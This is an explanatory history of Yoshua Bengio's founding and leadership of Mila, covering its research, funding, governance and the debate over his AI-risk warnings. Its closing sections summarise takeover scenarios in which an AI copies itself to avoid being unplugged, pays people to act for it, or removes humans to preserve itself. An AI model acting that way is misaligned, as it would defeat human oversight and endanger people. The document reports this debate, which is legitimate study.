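# Yoshua Bengio as founder and scientific director of Mila, 1993 to 2025

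## How did a small university lab become Mila?

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and professor at Université de Montréal, is one of the people most responsible for deep learning. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which learn their own representations of the data. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the outputs. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

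Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a non-profit research institute in Montreal built on a partnership between Université de Montréal and McGill University. It has more than 1,200 researchers in its community and over 140 professors. Bengio founded Mila and was its scientific director until 2025. The scientific director leads its research, while the president and chief executive runs the organisation. Since 2023 Bengio has also been one of the best-known people warning of catastrophic risk from AI, meaning that misuse or loss of human control could cause harm on a vast scale, up to human extinction.

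Mila gives its founding date as 1993, when Bengio started a small research group inside a computer science department. The institute took its present form in 2017, when the two universities became partners in it.

### Three people and an unfashionable subject

Bengio earned his doctorate at McGill in 1991, then held postdoctoral posts at MIT and at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where LeCun was a colleague. He joined Université de Montréal in September 1993, according to *Main titles and distinctions* on his website. His lab there was called Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs, or LISA, roughly "computing laboratory for adaptive systems".

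The lab began with three people. Bengio told Taylor (2018), in *Q&A with Yoshua Bengio*, that nobody else at the university was working on machine learning or neural nets, and that he accepted every student who came to him, which he later thought was a bit too generous. The university helped by having him teach two courses a year instead of three. After about seven years, a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded professorship, reduced that to one.

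The lab's early money came from grants and company contracts. The main grant-giver was NSERC, the federal agency for science and engineering research. In Bengio's experience, it cared less about whether researchers did what they had proposed than about whether the work turned out well. Neural networks had many industrial uses in the 1990s, and Bengio took contracts from companies and spent part of the proceeds on longer-term questions. He admitted to Taylor that this probably wasn't how the system was meant to work, though he thought the underfunding of basic research encouraged it. He spread himself over many applications as a result, and later regretted it.

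LISA had funding in its first decade but lacked standing among other researchers. By the late 1990s and early 2000s, most of the field had moved to other methods, and reviewers turned down papers because they were about neural networks. Students who worked on neural networks were taking a career risk. "I had to twist my students' arms to do work on neural nets," Bengio recalled in a remark that Deep Dojo collected.

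The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term research, made that risk easier to bear. In 2004 it launched a programme on neural networks, now called Learning in Machines & Brains, whose longtime members included Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, as Do (2025) recounts in *Reach 2025*. The programme had about $10 million over ten years for the whole group, not just Montreal. Bengio's dating of the field's low point is probably more accurate than that in Emerj's *The Rise of Neural Networks and Deep Learning in Our Everyday Lives*, which puts it around 2005. That would be after the start of the programme meant to revive the field.

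CIFAR's main contribution to LISA seems to have been a community with a respectable name for researchers whose papers kept being rejected. Bengio, like CIFAR itself, credits it with promoting the new wave of deep learning, but he says he paid for the lab with NSERC funding and company contracts. He knew Hinton's thinking independently of CIFAR. The two had been talking at a distance since the 1990s, and Bengio says those talks kept him on problems that mattered. CIFAR also ran summer schools. Bengio began his slides for the August 2007 school, *Deep Architectures for Baby AI*, by thanking nine people, including Aaron Courville, Pascal Lamblin and a doctoral student named Hugo Larochelle.

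As the group grew, Bengio pooled his own funding and let students work with whomever they liked, including other professors, without anyone first settling who would pay. He asked students to spend their days in the lab rather than at home. He took many interns from other universities and let PhD students who were good at supervising manage them. Bengio had no faith in collaborations that professors planned in advance, which he compared to arranged marriages.

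### A language model, a compiler, forgers and attention

The lab's first widely influential result was a way of predicting the next word in a sentence. Bengio presented an early version with Réjean Ducharme and Pascal Vincent in 2000. The standard method then was the n-gram model, a table of how often each word follows the previous two or so. Such tables run into the curse of dimensionality. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences of ten words, so almost any new sentence will be missing from the text used to build the table. The full paper, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003), proposed giving each word a vector, or list of numbers, and having a neural network learn the vectors and the predictions at the same time. Words that play similar roles end up with similar vectors. A model trained on "The cat is walking in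 the bedroom" therefore also gives a fair probability to "A dog was running in a room", because "dog" has a similar vector to "cat", and "room" to "bedroom".

The vectors had only 30 to 100 numbers each, for a vocabulary of around 17,000 words, and the model beat the best n-gram models on two collections of text. But it was slow, because the network had to compute a score for every word in the vocabulary for each prediction, whereas an n-gram table can look up the probability of a single word. Bengio and colleagues had to spread the work over many processors.

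The lab began developing Theano, a free software library, in 2008 to handle this kind of heavy computation. Researchers wrote mathematical expressions in Python, and Theano stored them as a graph of operations, simplified the graph, and turned it into fast code for an ordinary processor or a graphics chip. Its most useful feature for deep learning was automatic differentiation. Training a network requires knowing how the error would change if each connection changed slightly. Theano calculated those derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards through the graph, so researchers didn't have to work them out by hand. In *Theano*, Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) counted about 250 code contributors and 38,000 downloads in a single month. Other developers built easier tools on top of it, including Keras. *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023) reports that work on Theano stopped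 in 2017. By then, Google had a rival library, TensorFlow.

Ian Goodfellow, who finished his doctorate at LISA in 2014, was first author of the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks in June of that year. The aim was to make a network produce new examples, such as images, that resemble real ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. A generator *G* turns random noise *z* into a fake, and a discriminator *D* looks at an example *x* and gives the probability that it is real. They compared the two to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. Formally the networks play this game:

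$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator pushes the total up by rating real examples near 1 and fakes near 0, and the generator pushes it down. For a fixed generator, if an image is three times as likely to appear among the real data as among the fakes, the best possible discriminator rates it 3/(3+1), or 0.75. Once the fakes follow exactly the same distribution as the data, that discriminator rates every image one half and can do no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the game's only optimum, assuming networks of unlimited capacity. In their experiments, the method had the best score of the four they compared on handwritten digits (225 against 214 for the runner-up) and came second on faces. They also warned that a generator trained too far ahead of its discriminator may start producing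 nearly the same fake over and over.

The attention mechanism came a few months later and has probably mattered most. Neural translation systems at the time compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it, which worked badly for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described a system that instead kept a separate vector for each source word and learned how much weight to give each one when generating each word of the translation.

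Take the three-word sentence "the black cat", which should become "le chat noir". The system has written "le" and needs the next word. A small network scores how relevant each source word is at this point. Suppose the scores are 0, 1 and 3. (All the numbers here are invented.) To turn scores into weights that sum to 1, take the exponential of each and divide by the total, 23.80:

| Source word | Score | Exponential | Weight | Vector |
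|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (1, 0) |
| black | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 | (2, 2) |

The system then adds up the vectors in those proportions. The first number of the result is 0.04 × 1 + 0.11 × 0 + 0.84 × 2, and the second is calculated the same way. With unrounded weights, the result is about (1.73, 1.80). That is close to the vector for "cat", so the system writes "chat". For the next word the scores change, say to 0, 3 and 1. Now "black" has the weight of 0.84, the sum is about (0.27, 1.07), and the system writes "noir". Nobody programmed in the rule that French puts this adjective after the noun. The system learns to score the words as it learns to translate. In the real system each vector had 2,000 numbers instead of two.

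On a test of 3,003 English sentences for translation into French, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Moses, a conventional system, scored 33.3. Most of that gap came from rare words, because the neural systems' vocabularies were limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, a version of the attention system that had trained for longer scored 36.2 to Moses's 35.6. Attention also helped with long sentences. In a long definition of a doctor's right to admit patients, the older design rendered "based on his status as a health care worker" as "based on his state of health", while the version with attention translated it correctly. Researchers at Google later built the transformer, the design underneath today's large language models, around attention.

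Both 2014 papers reflect Bengio's openness to outside researchers. Dzmitry Bahdanau gave his affiliation as Jacobs University Bremen. Two of Goodfellow's co-authors were visitors, one from École Polytechnique and the other from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Bahdanau and his colleagues thanked the developers of Theano and listed CIFAR, NSERC and the Canada Research Chairs among their funders.

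Not all the students stayed. The 2016 Theano paper lists Goodfellow under both the Montreal lab and OpenAI. Larochelle, who earned his doctorate at LISA in 2009, later led Google's AI research lab in Montreal and became Mila's scientific director in September 2025 (Mila, 2025). BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director* identifies Bengio as Larochelle's former academic supervisor.

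### The other lab, at McGill

Mila grew out of two labs, and the 1993 date applies only to Bengio's, LISA. The other, the Reasoning and Learning Lab at McGill, dates from 2001, and its co-directors have included Doina Precup, Joëlle Pineau and Prakash Panangaden. It was strong in language processing and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. This work complemented LISA's more than it duplicated it. An undated McGill University brochure lists 60 graduate students in the lab, so it was much more than an addition to Bengio's group. McGill University's *Reasoning and Learning Lab* describes it as a core member of Mila with its own grants from NSERC, a Quebec research fund and the university.

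Companies noticed both labs. By January 2018, Precup was to direct a new Montreal lab for Google's DeepMind and Pineau one for Facebook (McCabe, 2018, *Rise of the machines*). The two groups seem to have been coming together before the universities formalized their partnership in 2017. An undated Investissement Québec announcement, *Google invests 4.5 million dollars in AI research in Montreal*, describes awards to faculty of the "Montréal Institute for Learning Algorithms" at both universities. That name suggests the announcement came before the partnership.

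### From LISA to MILA to Mila

That intermediate name, MILA for short, was in use by the summer of 2015. On 6 July, the Centre de recherches mathématiques, a mathematics research centre in Montreal, announced in *MILA* (2015) that MILA, headed by Bengio, had become one of its laboratories. The code for the 2014 attention paper was under an account called "lisa-groundhog", but this is weak evidence of when the name changed, since people are usually slow to rename code repositories. The exact date is uncertain, but late 2014 or the first half of 2015 fits the evidence best.

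In 2015 MILA was still a professor's lab, though a large one that could help draw nearly two hundred people to a summer school. Mila says it used this name only "briefly" before it incorporated in 2017 as Mila – Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. The institute was still writing its name in capitals in May 2018, when Mila (2018) announced Bengio's appointment as scientific director, a title he had not needed while the lab was his own.

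## What did Bengio build and run at Mila after 2017?

When Bengio became scientific director in May 2018, the federal and Quebec governments had already set aside money to turn his lab into an institute. They were responding to a loss of researchers. Around 2012 and 2013, companies such as Google and Facebook had begun to use deep learning in their products and to hire the academics who understood it. In March 2013, Google bought a year-old start-up that Hinton had founded with two graduate students. University administrators and company executives then lobbied for public funding, according to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy*. Bengio told the Canada School of Public Service that he had wanted Canada to have centres that would attract these researchers.

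### Where the money came from

In March 2017 the federal government proposed C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy that CIFAR would run (Government of Canada, *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The strategy supported three national institutes: Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Smith (2017) reported that the institutes had to hire more scientists, do more research and train more students in return for five years of funding.

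Mila and Vector received $44 million each and Amii about $28.6 million, according to the University of Toronto's *Canada’s AI Ecosystem*. It also lists $86.5 million for 80 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which support individual professors. Those figures add up to far more than the $125 million in the first federal round, so the institutes' shares must include most of the money for chairs. If so, about 70% of the round went to chairs, and being a national institute mostly meant having the means to recruit and keep professors. Mila's researchers held 20 of the early chairs. CIFAR awarded 11 of them to keep researchers and nine to hire them, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (Colleret and Gingras, 2020).

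Quebec gave Mila more than Ottawa. A steering committee that the province set up in 2017 recommended giving Mila $80 million over five years, with the last $15 million conditional on milestones. Colleret and Gingras put Quebec's contribution at $100 million, but that seems to be what the province had reserved for AI in Montreal as a whole. Mila (2019) reported $80 million. The federal share brought the total to about $124 million, nearly two thirds of it from Quebec.

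The federal government renewed the strategy with $443.8 million in 2021 and added $174 million in 2024. The second phase focused more on business. According to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, each institute could receive up to $20 million over five years to turn research into commercial applications and help companies adopt AI. CIFAR got $208 million over ten years for research and recruitment, including the upkeep of research centres at the three institutes.

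### Who decided what

Mila says it became a non-profit in 2018, a year after it incorporated. Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, and HEC Montréal, a business school, supported the two founding universities. Professors from four more Quebec institutions have since joined: Université Laval, Université de Sherbrooke, Concordia University and the École de technologie supérieure.

The first full board, elected in May 2018, had 12 members, half of them university officers. The others included Michael Sabia, who ran the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, the province's public pension fund manager, and a partner at the venture capital firm Inovia Capital. The chairman was Pierre Boivin, chief executive of the investment company Claridge. He was still chairman in August 2026, when Mila's *Board of Directors* page listed 11 members, six of them from universities.

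Bengio was not one of the 12. In April 2024 Mila's *Board of Directors* page listed him and Valérie Pisano, the president and chief executive since 2018, as observers, who normally attend without a vote. Pisano is a former McKinsey consultant with a degree in finance and economics.

The scientific director chairs Mila's Scientific Council and sets the strategic direction of its research, with help from associate scientific co-directors. The board sets up a committee to choose a new director. Bengio's formal powers were therefore fairly narrow. He could steer the research of professors employed by the universities and advise a board he didn't control. The mission he and Pisano had to deliver extended well beyond research to training, technology transfer and "social dialogue".

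### Growth, and what the Turing Award added

In January 2019 Mila moved into more than 90,000 square feet of a converted building in Mile-Ex, a former working-class district. The space had room for more than 375 of Mila's own people and 125 from partner companies and institutions. Dawn (2023) reported over 1,000 researchers by December 2023. By November 2025 Mila had over 140 professors, up from 35 in 2019. Some of that increase probably comes from affiliating professors at more universities rather than from new jobs.

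The budget grew too, at least at first. Mila received about $14.5 million from the two governments in the year to March 2019, and Quebec's next budget committed $32.5 million.

This growth began before Bengio won the Turing Award. The award was announced in March 2019, after both governments had committed their money and two months after the new building opened. Bengio's reputation was already attracting interest from industry and government. When Microsoft bought Maluuba, a language-technology company, in January 2017, one of its vice-presidents announced that Bengio would advise Microsoft too. In 2018, Quebec's steering committee cited his presence in its case for public investment. Colleret and Gingras link his consulting for Microsoft and IBM to the fame that the award made visible, but the Microsoft role came two years before the award. The prize may well have helped with later recruitment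 and renewals.

### Companies down the hall

The new building housed both companies and academics. Global News' *Massive new centre for AI research opens in Montreal* (2019) counted 13 corporate labs, involving companies such as Facebook, IBM and Samsung, and ten student start-ups. The Caisse and Mila also set up a space for young AI companies whose projects had to reflect "Mila's values and key research areas", according to La Caisse's *Québec’s first artificial intelligence start-ups will move into Mila in early 2019*. Microsoft and Google had labs nearby.

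Besides renting desks at Mila, industry partners co-wrote a third of the more than 2,000 papers its researchers had published since 2018, by Mila's own count. Nine of the 20 early chair-holders also had an industrial affiliation, including Precup, Pineau, Larochelle and Bengio, who was affiliated with Element AI. The number of industrial partners rose from more than 25 in 2020 to about 150, according to Canada's Top 40 Under 40's *Advisory Board*. In November 2026, Mila's *Industrial Partners* page included Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, the Bank of Canada and the city of Montreal.

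Companies contributed little money at first. Mila's accounts for the year to March 2019 show $194,000 in industry sponsorships and $264,000 in research contracts, about 3% of what the governments paid. The building had been open for only two months of that year, so these figures are a poor guide to what came later. Companies could also benefit from joining without making large payments. They could recruit students and work with professors, and Quebec gave them a tax credit of 14% to 30% on research they commissioned from the institute.

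### Element AI

Bengio and several partners founded Element AI in October 2016 to sell AI to businesses. In 2017, before it had a product, the company raised more than $130 million from investors including Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia and Tencent. Two years later it was struggling to deliver. At the start of 2019 it could not bid for government work as a top-level AI supplier because it had not completed five successful AI projects.

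In September 2019 Element AI raised another $200 million. This time about two thirds of the money was public, with $99 million from the Caisse and $33 million from the Quebec government. McKinsey, the next largest investor, put in about $19 million. Colleret and Gingras argue that private investors were losing confidence and that the province invested because the failure of such a prominent company would have embarrassed the government over its AI policy. The shift toward public money fits their argument but doesn't prove the province's motive. In November 2020 the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI for $230 million, down from an estimated value of over $600 million a year earlier.

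Bengio was on Element AI's board until at least October 2020 and was a major shareholder in a company that was its third-largest owner. He therefore had a personal stake in a firm that took public investment while he was advising governments on AI. In 2019 he still favored moving fast, saying that success meant having to "push on the gas as much as is reasonable". In 2023 he signed a letter asking AI labs to pause.

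### Too few people, too much public money?

Maxime Colleret and Yves Gingras, who study the history and sociology of science at Université du Québec à Montréal, mapped the boards and advisory committees behind Quebec's AI funding as of September 2019. They found 88 people and linked any two who sat on the same body. Bengio had direct links to 77 of them, while the next most connected people had 43. He was scientific director of Mila and of IVADO, a Montreal consortium for AI and data research. He was also chief scientist of the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme, and sat on the board of Scale AI, a federally backed consortium for AI in supply chains. Colleret and Gingras estimated that these four organisations would control more than $550 million of public money. Bengio also co-chaired Ottawa's advisory council on AI.

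That number overstates Bengio's power. More than half of the money belonged to Scale AI, where he was one of several board members. A link on the map also shows only that two people served together, not which of them got their way.

The steering committee that advised Quebec to give Mila $80 million is better evidence of a conflict of interest. One co-chair was Guy Breton, rector of Université de Montréal, which had co-founded Mila. The other was Boivin, who had become Mila's chairman in July 2017, almost a year before the committee published its advice. Six people on the committee had posts at Mila, including Bengio, who attended as an observer. Colleret and Gingras say that none of this broke the law, and they are right that it still looks bad. People who stood to benefit from the grant should not have recommended it, even if Mila was the obvious place to put the money.

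Colleret and Gingras also object to how much money went to one field. In 2019 Mila, Scale AI, IVADO and IVADO's commercial offshoot together received just over $80 million from Quebec, about $20 million more than the whole budget of the provincial fund for research in natural sciences and engineering. Colleret and Gingras predicted that the recipients would soon ask for more. In January 2026 the three national institutes and CIFAR asked Ottawa for $434 million in new funding (Hemmadi, 2026), though most publicly funded research centres ask for renewals. In Colleret and Gingras's study, Mila appears more open than its neighbours because it had filed accounts with the federal corporate registry, while Scale AI and IVADO's offshoot had not.

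For *Politique et financement de l'intelligence artificielle au Canada* (2021), Ana Brandusescu, then a professor of practice at McGill, combined 53 interviews with a keyword search of federal grants from 2007 to 2020. She concluded that public investment in AI mainly benefited the private sector and that a handful of universities and companies held most of the power. Of $1.1 billion in federal funding, 71.7% went to for-profit organisations, 15.7% to non-profits and 12.6% to universities.

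The 71.7% for-profit share depends heavily on how Scale AI is classified. Scale AI received $229.8 million, more than Brandusescu's total for either non-profits or universities, so she must have counted it as a business. Classing it as a non-profit, as Colleret and Gingras do, would cut the for-profit share to about 51%. Her choice is defensible, since Scale AI exists to fund projects with companies, but the finding is less stark than it looks. It is also of little use for understanding Mila, whose federal money went largely to academic chairs.

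The funders' replies appear in *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows to small group* (Hemmadi, 2021). Elissa Strome, who ran the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton already had a critical mass of AI researchers, and that some chairs were based elsewhere. Her point is a good reason for choosing Montreal, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest on the steering committee. The federal industry department cited its advisory council as a sign that it took ethics seriously, which is a weak answer when critics are complaining about who sits on such councils. Hemmadi also noted that governments got back the money they had put into Element AI, so the public seems to have avoided a loss.

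### The Montreal Declaration and COVI

In these years, Mila's public position focused on responsible AI, meaning work on social effects such as bias, privacy and human rights. Its main reference point was the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence. Université de Montréal led its development and published it in 2018. The declaration's ten principles include privacy, equity and democratic participation. When Mila's new building opened, Breton said that Mila and its members had enshrined their values in the declaration, and Bengio promised a "socially responsible" use of AI.

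Brandusescu objected that the principles had no legal force and left too much room for interpretation. She also wrote that a small group of Montreal AI figures had held the consultation behind closed doors. That is hard to reconcile with the citizens' proposals that the organisers published and she cites, although a small group could still have controlled the final text. Her point about enforcement is stronger, because a company could endorse every principle without changing anything it does.

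In spring 2020, Mila led the design of COVI, a phone app for tracing contacts of people with COVID-19. Simpler apps sent a warning only after a contact had tested positive. COVI was meant to warn people earlier by using machine learning to estimate each user's risk from symptoms, health conditions and encounters. This required more personal information, so the designers proposed that an independent non-profit oversee the data to keep it away from governments and companies. The Canadian government rejected COVI and in June 2020 announced COVID Alert, a simpler app that told users if they had been near someone who later reported a positive test.

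## Did Bengio's warnings become Mila's own position?

Mila adopted Bengio's warnings only in part. By late 2024 it had taken up AI safety as a research subject and described itself as a leader in the field. Bengio had been warning since the spring of 2023 that AI might wipe out humanity, but Mila seems never to have said so in its own name. Three of its professors had publicly argued that this risk was the wrong priority.

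Bengio often signed as "Founder and Scientific Director at Mila", which makes his views easy to mistake for Mila's. His signature committed nobody else there, and Mila's press office could publicise his views without endorsing them. A statement by Mila or its chief executive, or a campaign run by its staff, would be better evidence of an institutional position.

### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio knew the argument for existential risk years before he accepted it. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says he understood the reasoning, but human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and he carried on with his work, "somehow looking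 the other way".

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him more. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at deliberate reasoning. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably achieved this with more computing power, longer training and more or better data, without any new principle. He had been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning, so he could see a possible path to human-level AI. He now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

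He also worried that someone could easily make a harmless chatbot harmful, perhaps with a little extra training or a program like AutoGPT, which gave a chatbot goals and let it act on the internet. After reading more of the safety literature, he concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He wrote that he thought constantly of his 20-month-old grandchild. The first person he thanks at the end of the essay is Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive.

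### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, and Mila helped publicize it. Mila's *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2023) invited journalists to question Bengio and two people from the Future of Life Institute, including its president, the physicist Max Tegmark. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* quoted him as saying that six months would not be enough, "but we have to start somewhere". Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* gave his reasons and included his admission that he probably would not have signed a year earlier.

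Mila presented all of this as news about Bengio. IVADO, where he was also scientific director, went further two days later. In IVADO's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the consortium "adds its voice" to the call for a pause and mentions that several of its leaders had signed. Mila apparently chose not to publish a similar statement.

Pisano probably did sign the letter. e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) and EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* both reproduce an early list of signatories that gives her name and her title at Mila. That list was unreliable. Patriquin (2023), in *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt*, reported that Bill Gates and Sam Altman had disappeared from it and that other people denied signing. But Pisano herself confirmed to Patriquin's newspaper, The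 Logic, that Bengio had knowingly signed, which would have been an obvious time to mention it if her own name was there by mistake. A chief executive's signature is closer to an institutional position than a scientist's is, but it still falls short of what IVADO did.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a single sentence calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Bengio directly after Hinton, as a professor at "U. Montreal / Mila". BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn “risk of extinction from AI”* reports that the roughly 350 signatories included other Mila researchers, but doesn't name them. Bengio therefore had some support at Mila, but these researchers signed as individuals, and Mila had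 more than 120 professors at the time.

### Mila's campaign for a Canadian AI law

Mila itself campaigned for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). François-Philippe Champagne, the federal innovation minister, had introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have required companies with "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. The bill left much of the detail to later regulations, including the definition of "high-impact".

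On 18 April 2023, a group of researchers and executives published an open letter urging Parliament to move AIDA forward before the summer. Mila had circulated the letter, and 78 people had signed it by the time of Hemmadi's report, *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law* (2023). Hemmadi obtained an email in which a Mila executive asked for signatures. The executive said that the minister, Champagne, was concerned about delays and had "solicited the support" of his AI advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired. Champagne had called the council to an emergency meeting four days before the letter was published.

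The email named Hinton as a signatory, along with the heads of several large companies, including Claridge, which Mila's chairman has also run. None of them appeared on the published list. A Mila spokesperson said that Hinton had withdrawn and that the organisers had decided on a short list of people from the AI sector.

The campaign argued for passing AIDA quickly, saying that it balanced protection with innovation and that an early law would attract business to Canada. In the passages that BetaKit's *Academics, CEOs push for AI regulation* quotes, the signatories listed the risks of discrimination, bias, misinformation, harm to mental health and disruption of the labour market. They came closest to Bengio's larger fear when they predicted that "other critical risks will most likely arise" as systems grew more powerful. A company could agree with all this and still reject talk of extinction.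 Nicole Janssen of AltaML, an AI company in Edmonton, signed the AIDA letter, but six weeks later she told BetaKit that nobody at AltaML had signed the extinction statement because its wording was "overly alarmist".

Bengio's warnings helped the campaign politically. When Champagne called on MPs to advance the bill, he shared news reports about the warnings and the pause letter. But Mila seems to have been helping a minister with a stalled bill at least as much as adopting Bengio's views. Mila also depended on federal money, which made it an awkward organiser for a campaign that a federal minister wanted.

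Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, sat on the same advisory council and did not sign. She objected that the government had consulted nobody before introducing AIDA, and that the minister who promoted the AI industry would also enforce the law against it. She saw no advantage in being first, especially as the regulations would take at least two more years.

Michael Geist, another Ottawa law professor, thought the timetable was unrealistic. The House of Commons had at most 43 sitting days left before the summer, and Bill C-27 combined AIDA with a major privacy reform and a new privacy tribunal. He wanted the government to drop AIDA, consult the public and make privacy the priority.

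Bengio answered this kind of criticism before the Commons industry committee on 5 February 2024. Other witnesses had asked for a complete redraft. He replied that "an imperfect law with regulations to be adopted later is better than no law", as Tech Newsday's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament* (2024) reported. He also asked for changes that would have brought the bill closer to his own concerns:

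- Companies would have to register AI systems above a certain capacity as soon as the bill became law, with information on their safety and security.
- The definition of high-impact systems would include threats to national security and to society.
- Developers would have to show that a system was safe before they had finished training it.

Bengio told the committee that AI as capable as humans might arrive within two decades, possibly within a few years. The quoted parts of the Mila letter contain no similar prediction.

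In April 2024 nearly 60 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International's English-speaking Canadian section, asked the government to withdraw AIDA. ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024), from a coalition of civil liberties groups, gives their reasons. On the first day of the committee's study, the government had promised a major rewrite, so people had prepared comments on a text that was about to change. It had also budgeted $2 billion for the AI industry but $5.1 million for the new AI and data commissioner, an eighth of what the privacy commissioner received.

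The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the session of Parliament. Bengio was right that delay could leave Canada with no law, and Geist had correctly judged the timetable and the danger of combining the bills, since the privacy reform died too. The critics had the better case on procedure, but it is hard to see how withdrawing the bill in 2023 would have produced a better law before the session ended.

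### The professors who disagreed

In July 2023 three Mila professors, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, replied to the extinction statement in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, written with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and published in the magazine Noema. The four accepted that AI could kill many people, for example through flawed software in a nuclear weapons system, and that a superintelligent AI might one day cause extinction. They denied only that the risk of extinction deserved to be a global priority.

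They argued that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing the climate or its habitat, and that intelligence isn't the deciding factor. Plants, for example, probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, though many of the species that died were likely more intelligent. AI doesn't compete with people for resources, they wrote, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligent system would presumably understand this and want to keep people alive.

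That would change only if machines could do everything from mining metals to building power stations. Robotics was advancing far more slowly than software, so Richards and colleagues expected full automation to take a long time, with many natural checkpoints where people could step in. People would also have to build the data centres, and governments could refuse to give AI control of weapons.

They compared the case for acting anyway to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation can justify almost anything. They thought that because attention and money are finite, focusing on extinction would draw them away from surveillance, manipulation and bias. For example, a ban on releasing powerful models openly might help prevent a rogue AI, but it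 could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

Bengio addressed many of these points in two essays, though neither is a direct reply. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, he argued that an AI without a body could still pay or persuade people to act for it, and that criminals might do well-paid jobs without knowing who the client was. He also doubted that people could always unplug a dangerous system, because it might copy itself or become more powerful without anyone noticing, and people who depended on it might resist.

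Bengio discussed robotics in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, from July 2024. A company with one AI as good as the best human AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, which would speed up AI research and then robotics. Once robots could do the physical work, an AI with the goal of preserving itself would have a reason to get rid of the people who might turn it off. AI's dependence on people, which had reassured Richards and colleagues, could therefore be temporary.

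The two sides differ mainly over probabilities, and Bengio's FAQ contains a formula that helps to show where. It multiplies the chances of several events, assuming no major change in regulation:

$$P = P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr) \times (1-P_D)$$

*P<sub>A</sub>* is the chance that within ten years people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. *P<sub>B</sub>* is the chance that someone then tells it to do something catastrophic, and *P<sub>C</sub>* is the chance that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *P<sub>D</sub>* is the chance that existing defences stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first three are each 50% and *P<sub>D</sub>* is 80%. If B and C are independent, the chance of at least one is 75%, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. Someone more confident in the defences might set *P<sub>D</sub>*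 at 99%, which cuts the risk to about 0.4%.

Even a 0.4% chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would mean an expected loss of about 30 million lives. This calculation doesn't require infinite quantities, so the comparison with Pascal's wager fails unless the probability is far smaller. Bengio made a similar point with a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He conceded that such guesses could not settle policy alone. Richards and colleagues called extinction "extremely unlikely" but gave no probability.

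They also suggested that most AI researchers didn't really believe in the danger, since they kept working and would not want governments to control AI as they do nuclear weapons. That may be true of many who signed the extinction statement, but not of Bengio, who had asked for a pause and, in the FAQ, proposed leaving the most powerful systems to neutral international organisations.

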